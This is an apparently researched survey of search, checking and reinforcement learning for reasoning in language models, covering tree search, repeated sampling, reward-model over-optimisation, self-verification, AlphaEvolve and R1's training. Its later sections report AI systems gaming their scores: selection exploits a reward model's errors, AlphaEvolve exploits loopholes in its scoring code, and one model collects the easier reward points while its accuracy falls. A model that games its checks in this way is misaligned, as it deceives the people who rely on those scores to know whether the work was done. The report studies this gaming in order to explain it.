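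A search procedure that takes actions must be able to return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy for many text tasks, because the program can give the model the earlier text again. This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Which design choices matter

Computer scientists have studied the same choices for decades as heuristic search. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes a dozen published systems in those terms and finds that the order of the search tends to depend on the length of the solution. When solutions are short, such as the three steps of the Game of 24, the systems rank several partial solutions against each other at every step. When solutions are longer, as in Blocksworld plans, they usually follow one path to its end before comparing it with others.

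Keeping only the best few candidates makes the amount of computation manageable. If the search keeps five per level, computation grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. But the search never revisits a discarded candidate, so one bad rating early on can eliminate the only solution.

Sharon also identifies wasted work that a classical planner would avoid. In the example above, doing 13 − 9 before 10 − 4 leaves the same 4 and 6 as doing them in the opposite order. But the two orders produce different texts, so a program that compares texts will explore both. In this game the program could easily compare the remaining numbers instead, but recognising that two half-written arguments have reached the same point is an unsolved problem.

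These systems differ most from classical search in how they score states. A*, the classic algorithm for finding shortest paths, ranks each state by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* is guaranteed to find a shortest path. Straight-line distance works for road journeys, since no road is shorter. The systems Sharon surveys all score states using a model's judgement, usually of the chance of success rather than the distance remaining. None calculates an estimate from the rules of its task. Some later systems do run A* over language-model reasoning, but their estimates are learned or guessed, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

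Sharon ran no experiments, so the survey shows what designers chose but not how much each choice helped. The best evidence for that comes from tests that remove or replace one part of a system.

In the Game of 24, the program still solved 45 per cent of the puzzles when it kept only one candidate per step instead of five, which preserved most of the gain. Proposing operations and rating the results therefore mattered more than keeping many candidates. Yao and colleagues also gave one of GPT-4's two jobs to the weaker GPT-3.5, and found that performance depended more on good proposals than on good ratings. The system solved 64 per cent when GPT-3.5 did the rating and 31 per cent when it did the proposing.

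In 5 × 5 crosswords, where early words constrain later ones, Tree of Thoughts got 60 per cent of the words right, but only 20 per cent when it could not backtrack. Pruning helped on average, but it sometimes made the search abandon a correct grid because GPT-4 had rejected a valid word. For example, GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". With pruning off, the search found three solutions that it otherwise missed.

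Zhou and colleagues' tests on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, point the same way. The full LATS system answered 63 per cent correctly. Without the notes on past failures it answered 58 per cent, with a simple depth-first search 42, and without the model's scores 37. The best of 50 ordinary attempts got 38 per cent, so a tree without those scores was no better than trying repeatedly. (All these methods could find out whether a submitted answer was correct, which a real user's assistant could not.)

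### How to spend a fixed amount of computation

A language model can use a given amount of computation to write many separate answers, revise one answer repeatedly or search a tree of partial answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues proposed choosing between these strategies according to the difficulty of the question. They had a model answer each maths question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five groups by how often it succeeded. For each group, they found the strategy that worked best with a given amount of computation, then applied it to new questions of the same difficulty. The model's own success rate predicted the benefit of extra computation better than the difficulty labels people had given the questions.

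The benefit of tree search should depend on how hard the question is. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a question and something can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts will succeed about 97 per cent of the time, so tree search can add little. If its chance is one in a thousand, even a hundred attempts will succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. Looking for a good first step and building on it then makes more sense, provided something can recognise such a step.

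A system has to know how hard a question is before it can choose how to generate answers. Generating 2,048 answers to estimate difficulty is impractical if the system will then generate only ten, so it needs an estimate that takes less compute. The length of the model's working is one clue, because *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems, whether or not they have reasoning training.

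*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends on difficulty, and also heavily on which model proposes the steps and which process reward model judges them. A process reward model is a separate network trained to score individual steps. The best strategy for one pair of models may be a poor choice for another.

### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. Its report on R1 lists Monte Carlo tree search among the approaches that did not work, explaining that the space of possible next tokens is vast and that a value model that can score reasoning in fine detail is hard to train.

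The first problem is that language, unlike chess, has far too many possible steps to try them all, so a search depends on the few that the model proposes. When a model lists several options in one response, they tend to be variations on the same idea, so Sharon expects separate samples to be more varied. But Yao and colleagues found that lists worked better for short thoughts, such as a single equation, where separate samples would often repeat each other.

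The second problem is that a finished answer reveals little about the steps that led to it. A wrong answer shows that some step failed but not which one, and a right answer can follow from two errors that cancel out. The result of a game also reveals little about individual moves, but AlphaZero's value network could learn from millions of games with exact rules. If a value model for reasoning is unreliable, the search will favour steps that the model rates too highly. In a training loop like AlphaZero's, the language model would then learn to produce more of these steps.

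The successful systems described so far avoid at least one of these problems. The Game of 24 leaves at most three numbers to judge after the first step. RAP's Blocksworld program supplies the legal moves, and MAV, the board-game model from Google DeepMind, learned its values from existing game engines. DeepSeek tried to improve a general reasoning model without such help. Its failure shows that the AlphaZero method doesn't transfer easily, but one company's failure doesn't rule out later success. Other researchers have continued to build value models for text. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes one method, ReST-MCTS*, that scores the entire argument so far, whereas RAP scores only the latest action and the state it leads to.

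### Tree search against one long chain of thought

Most of these experiments compared search with short chains of thought from models that had no reasoning training. Reasoning models are a stronger baseline, because they can already try an approach, detect an error and start again within a single long chain of thought.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* claims that a 7-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen test-time strategy beat both o1 and R1 on two sets of competition maths problems, and was more efficient. These conditions favour search because every question has one short, exact answer and the small model is helped by a process reward model trained to score mathematical steps. The reward model also uses computation, and its training gives the system knowledge that the small model lacks. This is good evidence that search can make a small model competitive in mathematics, but it doesn't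 show that the same would happen in a field without a trained reward model.

In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) build search into a reasoning model's chain of thought. Reasoning models often start a new step with a word such as "Wait", "So" or "Alternatively", which sets the direction of what follows. At each step, their program pauses the model, tries and scores every word on a short list, and then lets the model continue. One part of the score estimates which word a larger model would choose, and the other estimates how far along the solution is. The search takes little compute because the program looks only one word ahead.

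On four sets of questions, the method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by 4.0 points and shortened its output by 22 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points, with a similar reduction in output. Ordinary chains of reasoning therefore contain much unnecessary reasoning, and choosing directions more carefully can remove some of it.

Two features of the experiment make the gain harder to interpret. Ling and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of the improvement may come from more answers finishing within the limit. The scorer had also learned from a larger model. In a separate test, letting a larger model choose just the first token of each step, less than 3 per cent of the text, raised accuracy by 6.2 points. So the search may have helped partly by passing on what the larger model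 had learned about which step to take next.

Methods that shorten the chain without searching did almost as well as the search. On the 7-billion-parameter model, one called Laser cut the length by 22 per cent and gained 1.8 points. Another, AdaptThink, was slightly more accurate than the search on two of the four sets, though its answers were longer.

Ling and colleagues report the length of the final output, not the total computation. A fair comparison would also count discarded branches, calls to the judge and the computation used to switch between branches. These can be large. LATS, for example, used about 173,000 tokens for each HotPotQA question it got right. Giving a single chain the same budget is not straightforward either, because *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* cites evidence that very long deliberation can make answers worse by carrying early mistakes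 forward. In September 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues still listed evaluation at matched budgets among the field's central open problems in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*.

Existing results suggest that explicit search does best when the model proposing steps is small or weak and a program can list the moves or a trained judge can score partial solutions, as in Blocksworld and competition maths. A single long chain of reasoning needs no such judge while it runs, so it can be used on almost any question. Both approaches are subject to a caution from Cai and colleagues that more sampling reduces random errors but leaves any error that all the samples share.

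## How the quality of the checker limits a search

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to search with a language model. The model generates many answers to the same question, and a checker picks one. Because there is no tree or backtracking, the checker's effect on the result is easy to see.

If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 2 per cent of the time has about an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts.

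Now suppose the checker passes every right answer but also 2 per cent of wrong ones, and the program submits the first answer that passes. On each attempt, the model has a 0.02 chance of producing a right answer, which always passes, and a 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. The submitted answer is therefore right only about half the time (0.02/0.0396), however many attempts the model makes.

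| Attempts | At least one is right | The submitted answer is right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 51% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. If the checker passes a fraction τ of right answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the chance of submitting a right answer after *N* attempts is

(τp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = τp + f(1 − p)

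The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes the checker, and it grows with more attempts. The fraction in front is the chance that a passing answer is right, and more attempts don't change it.

This ceiling falls as questions get harder. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, an answer chosen by the same checker will be right less than 5 per cent of the time. Search is most useful when good answers are rare, which is also when a checker's mistakes do the most damage. Generating more attempts also produces more wrong answers that the checker passes. In the original example, a 95 per cent success rate would require a checker that passes only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

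### Finding right answers and recognising them

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between finding right answers and selecting them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered each of 128 competition maths problems up to 10,000 times. At least one answer was right on 82.9 per cent of the problems with 100 attempts, and on 98.44 per cent with 10,000. The best of the usual methods for choosing one answer to submit, majority voting and scoring by a reward model, chose a right answer on 40.50 per cent of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41 per cent with 10,000.

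A majority vote fails when the right answer appears in only 1 per cent of the samples. A reward model could in principle pick that answer, if the working behind rare right answers is recognisably better than the working behind wrong ones. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached right answers to easier school problems, and found over 90 per cent sound. This suggests that a better checker could have used the working to identify right answers.

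The 98 per cent figure may still overstate the model's ability. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep Guessing?* that the answers to standard test questions often come from a small set of common answers. For some models, listing the most common answers in the training set produced the correct answer to more questions than repeated sampling did.

Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, Brown and colleagues raised the share of reports a DeepSeek model resolved from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. But the tests that selected the winning programs also graded them, so a wrong program that passed them would have counted as a success. For 11.3 per cent of the reports, the tests could give different results for the same program.

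In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs using the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and graded them using much more thorough tests. Weak models' programs were more likely than stronger models' programs to pass the original tests but fail the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

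Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for each faulty program that passed. Even when they ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because a faulty program is most likely to pass before a correct one on the problems that need many attempts. When the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

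Iyengar seems to find the opposite about strong models. On HumanEval, 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass, but it makes far fewer. If a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and 31 per cent of its mistakes pass, about 97 per cent of its passing programs are right. If a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and 1.5 per cent of its mistakes pass, about 88 per cent of its passing programs are right. A developer who switches to a stronger proposer should therefore test the checker again, since its old error rate no longer applies.

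### Searching against a learned score

Where no tests exist, developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then submit the answer with the highest score. As attempts increase, success can fall instead of leveling off as it does with a pass-or-fail checker, because choosing the highest score may select the answers that the reward model overrates most.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they had a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, a small reward model chose its favourite, and the large one supplied the "true" score of that choice. As *n* grew, the true score followed

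R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, α measures the initial benefit of selecting, and β measures how quickly the small reward model's errors offset that benefit. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because *d* grows slowly with the number of answers, a search can go on for a long time before the decline shows. Ten answers give a *d* of about 1.2, a thousand give 2.4 and 60,000 give 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Training the small reward model on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced the over-optimisation.

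This experiment used a model in place of people, so it can't show on its own that real tasks behave the same way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found a similar decline on questions with known answers. When a reward model chose among answers to GSM8K's school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers per question. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

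Their remedy was to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the program lowers that answer's score. This kept accuracy on the school problems at 81.1 per cent with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the same combination still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent.

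A flawed score doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so searching harder does no harm. The effect of errors depends on whether they favour the answers that the search will select. According to Iyengar, as the number of answers grows, the success rate approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. That share may be low even if the reward model is good on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as search increases: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

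### Letting the model propose and other programs check

Kambhampati's group has worked out his proposal to leave the checking of plans to outside programs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop with the following steps:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Translators, which may themselves be language models, put the plan into the form each checker needs.
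3. "Hard" checkers test whether the plan would work, for example whether each action's preconditions hold. "Soft" checkers, which may also be language models, comment on matters such as style.
4. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every hard checker accepts the plan, or when the attempts run out.

People help describe the domain for the hard checkers and clarify what the user wants, but they don't guide the model through each attempt, so they can't steer it towards an answer they already know.

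If the hard checkers are sound (they never pass a bad plan), any plan the loop returns is correct according to their description of the world. The loop can still fail if that description is wrong or if the model never proposes a good plan. With a standard plan-checking program called VAL, the loop solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 per cent when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. The checker was just as good in both cases, so the drop came from the model's worse proposals.

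Anyone with a complete description of the domain could run a classical planner instead, and Kambhampati and colleagues agree that, where such a planner works, it can use orders of magnitude less computation. They expect their framework to be useful for problems too varied for one planner, where several programs can each check one aspect. In a travel-planning test, separate checkers covered aspects such as the budget and the variety of attractions. The checkers raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate about sixfold from 0.7 per cent, but it still failed nearly every time.

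### Models that check their own answers

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that a map colouring gives neighbouring countries different colours, but finding one that does may take a long search. In his Communications of the ACM column, Kambhampati rejected the common inference that a language model should therefore be better at criticising plans than at writing them. He argued that the difference in difficulty applies to programs that work through the problem, and that a model that retrieves a plausible answer may retrieve an equally unreliable verdict.

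*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In one set-up, GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, up to 15 times. In others, a sound program checked the answers. Depending on the set-up, it told GPT-4 only that an answer was wrong, named the first error, or gave no feedback while GPT-4 made up to 15 fresh attempts.

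| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker: "wrong" only | Sound checker: first error | Sound checker: fresh attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, mostly because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 incorrect ones. A colouring that GPT-4 had approved was therefore less likely to be right (5 in 30) than one picked at random (118 in 500). Tree of Thoughts had used GPT-4's ratings successfully in the Game of 24, but it had GPT-4 rate partial solutions and kept several of them, so one bad rating was less likely to make the search fail.

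Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and having a sound checker, and that the content of the criticism matters little. Their results on three tasks support this. In ordinary Blocksworld, however, telling the model its first error raised success from 60 to 87 per cent, while fresh attempts raised it only to 68 per cent. Feedback can evidently help when the model understands the domain well enough to use it.

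Later papers report better results from self-checking. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-critique raised accuracy from 18.9 to 32.8 per cent on delivery problems with up to eight packages, and to 93.2 per cent on a simpler set. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) claims that a better prompting method without an outside checker can beat earlier results that relied on one.

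*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) helps explain why results differ. It trained small transformers to check their own steps in puzzles such as Sudoku, and found that checking improves reasoning if the model seldom rejects correct steps. GPT-4 fell far short of this condition in graph colouring. Learning to check also made the small transformers better at proposing steps, even with checking turned off. Something similar may happen in reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 began to recheck its work during reinforcement learning, although the reward depended mainly on correct final answers.

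These results count against the broad claim that models can't improve by self-criticism. They fit better with a qualification in Kambhampati and colleagues' paper, which allows that models can learn to verify plans, though without a guarantee of correctness. A model that catches most of its errors is useful for short tasks, but a long search will still turn up wrong answers that it fails to catch. R1 learned to check itself in training that relied on an outside check of its answers.

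### Where checking is exact

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is an example of search with an almost ideal checker. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program verifies every step and rejects invalid arguments, however fluent they are.

A version of Gemini first translated about a million ordinary maths problems into tens of millions of formal statements, to give AlphaProof enough practice problems. Some translations were inaccurate, but these can still be good exercises because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove whatever statement it receives. Its network suggests the next step based on what remains to be proved. Lean carries out the step and returns the remaining goals, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's decides which line to pursue. When the search finds a proof or a disproof, the network trains on it, which helps AlphaProof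 solve harder statements. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point below gold. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had translated the problems into Lean. This translation matters because Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem the examiners set.

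Finding such proofs does not require a formal checker. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Human graders still had to check that the proofs were correct.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar loop to programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks a promising version from a database of earlier ones, shows it to Gemini models along with other good versions and their scores, and asks for changes. It then runs and scores the new version, and adds the better ones to the database. The models' weights do not change, so what the system learns during a run is stored in the database.

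AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of model samples, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system that Kambhampati and colleagues cite as an example of their approach, typically needed millions. Better proposers can greatly reduce the number of candidates a search needs. AlphaEvolve could also spend hours of computation on scoring one program, which is practical only if there are few candidates.

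A score from running code is only as exact as the code that computes it. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring, such as excessive tolerance for approximate solutions. They could find and close these loopholes because they knew what conditions a valid solution had to satisfy.

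### Essays, strategies and research directions

No program can test an essay by running it or prove that a company's strategy is right. So developers often propose using other language models as judges, or having a model write a rubric (a list of criteria) and score each item. The best way to test a judge is on questions with known answers, where its mistakes are visible.

Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1 per cent of right answers but also 50.7 per cent of wrong ones. Taking a majority of nine verdicts raised these figures to 95.5 and 53.4 per cent, so the extra judging was practically useless. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking a majority of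 nine led to a quarter fewer wrong answers being accepted and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

A more elaborate score that combined many judges and reward models chose the right answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81 per cent for the judges alone, but it did worse than a single judge on GPQA. These judges are weaker than the best models of autumn 2026, which may well make fewer mistakes. But Iyengar could tell which method to trust only by comparing verdicts with known answers. The nearest equivalent for an essay is the opinion of readers, who disagree, and for a research direction it may be a result that arrives years later. Whether models can acquire the judgement to do without such evidence is a separate question.

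Rubrics work best when their items are concrete. In the travel-planning test, a language model listed most of the checks a plan would need and wrote working code for several of them, with light human supervision. It is easy to write code that checks a budget limit, but not code that checks whether an argument is original, and a model scoring originality may reward signs of it instead.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in training. A model received separate points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded, for the right format and for a correct answer, and it learned to collect the easier points. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar case from work by Wahi. A changed prompt raised the measured agreement between a model's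 explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the references' wording, but the model became no better at identifying defects. One remedy for the first failure would be to give no credit for citations unless the answer is correct, but that requires a way to check correctness, which essays and strategies lack.

A program can check parts of many open-ended tasks. For a business plan, it can confirm that the figures add up, the deadlines are possible and the suppliers exist, and a search can safely discard any number of plans that fail these checks. The judge must still assess whether customers will want the product. If nobody has measured how often the judge is wrong, it is safer to have it choose among five surviving plans than among five hundred, because the larger set is more likely to contain a bad plan that it overrates.

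## Planning that a model learns to do itself

If a reasoning model plans without a search program, it does so in the text it writes or in its activations. The text matters because some problems need more successive steps than the network's fixed number of layers can perform in one forward pass.

### What written steps make possible

One such problem is deciding whether a truck can get from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. Tracing routes takes longer on a bigger map, but the network has the same number of layers however many towns there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering a question of *n* tokens.

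| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only a fairly small class of problems (called TC⁰), which excludes the route problem |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still not the route problem |
| About *n* | Also anything that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as following the ball in a shell game with five cups |
| About *n*² | Also the route problem |
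| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The exclusions depend on conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. Before the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position on the tape. It then uses attention, which looks up earlier tokens, to find the last symbol written there, so the text serves as the machine's memory. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can imitate any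 Turing machine.

The route problem is the planning problem from the start of this report, with every state and action already drawn on the map. A transformer can solve it for maps of every size if it writes out enough intermediate steps, but not if it answers immediately. The theorem doesn't rule out a particular network handling all maps up to some size in a single pass.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point this out, and add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle for planning problems with short descriptions. A few lines of text can describe the delivery problem with ten packages, but its map has about 39 million states, so a chain of thought that recorded each state would need at least 39 million tokens.

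A longer chain of thought isn't always better. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each step as a choice among *m* options and argue that the chance of a wrong choice grows in proportion to *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. If *d* is 4, the error grows with the square root of *m*. For a task with 4,096 possible answers, choosing in one step then gives a relative error of 64. Two choices among 64 options give 8 + 8 = 16, four choices among eight give about 11, and twelve choices between two give about 17. The best number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), about 7 in this example, and splitting the task more finely than that makes the answer less reliable. This calculation counts any wrong step as a failure, so it doesn't cover cases where the model notices a mistake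 and goes back.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented early reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples of long reasoning.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right (it matches the known solution, or the code passes its tests) and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward for using the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

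advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight answers in a group use the required format, so their rewards differ only by correctness. If two are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one update. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

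Unlike AlphaZero's network, R1-Zero had no search to learn from, since DeepSeek had tried tree search and abandoned it. It could learn only from its own attempts, so it needed to succeed occasionally before training could help.

R1-Zero succeeded often enough to learn. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to stop, re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches. But its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the released R1 first on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, and then in further rounds on a broader mixture of tasks.

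The model received no reward for backtracking itself. Suppose it makes a mistake in all eight attempts at a question, but in one it happens to write "wait, that can't be right" and corrects the mistake. Only that attempt receives the reward for a right answer, so the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including "wait". After many such updates, the model backtracks more often in places where doing so has tended to lead to a right answer. This way of assigning credit is crude, because the same update also makes the original mistake more likely.

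This works only if the model already writes "wait" occasionally. Base models do, because their training text is full of people correcting themselves. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 answers from a base model to the hardest questions of the 2024 AIME. The correct answers tended to have long chains of thought in which the model reflected on its work, although it had received no reinforcement learning.

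### Whether the training adds ability

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to reason in new ways, or it might make the model use what it already had more reliably. Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning on checked answers. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* answers was right, a measure called pass@*k*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Given 128 attempts at each problem in one set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version.

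An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on one to 90 per cent and lowers it on the other to zero. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

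Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's chains of thought, so it might have written similar ones anyway. Lucky guesses explain little of this overlap. The researchers read the working behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 school maths problems it solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's chains of thought outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it could learn from reasoning it wouldn't have produced itself.

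Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a similar view by controlling which strategies a model knew. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in an invented number system, so that it couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards. The researchers taught some copies of the model one strategy and other copies both, then trained all of them by reinforcement learning on longer problems.

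Models that knew only the forward strategy levelled off at about 60 per cent accuracy, and models that knew only the backward strategy levelled off at about 50 per cent. Models that knew both reached at least 95 per cent, mostly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. They also got better at carrying out each strategy, but only when the training problems were harder than those they had already learned from. No model that lacked a strategy invented it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that R1's backtracking may have become common in the same way, because training selected a habit the model already had.

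Several replies dispute the measure that Yue and colleagues used. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It argues that, by this measure, training does promote correct reasoning.

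Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 falls because models are trained for too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already practically 1 (1 − (7/8)^256). Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the single-attempt accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter maths model rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

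They then trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight. A model trained with R1's method would learn nothing from these, but a fixed penalty for wrong answers can still push the model away from approaches that fail. On difficult tests, this raised pass@256 above the base model's. Even with ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. This shows that the decline isn't inevitable, but it doesn't settle whether the base model could have found the new solutions with more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

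*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the distinction between new and old ability is also less clear for long problems, because errors compound with each step. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a hundred-step solution about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model will succeed about once in 170 attempts. The model could already do each step, but the complete solution is effectively new, and once it appears occasionally, reinforcement learning can make it common.

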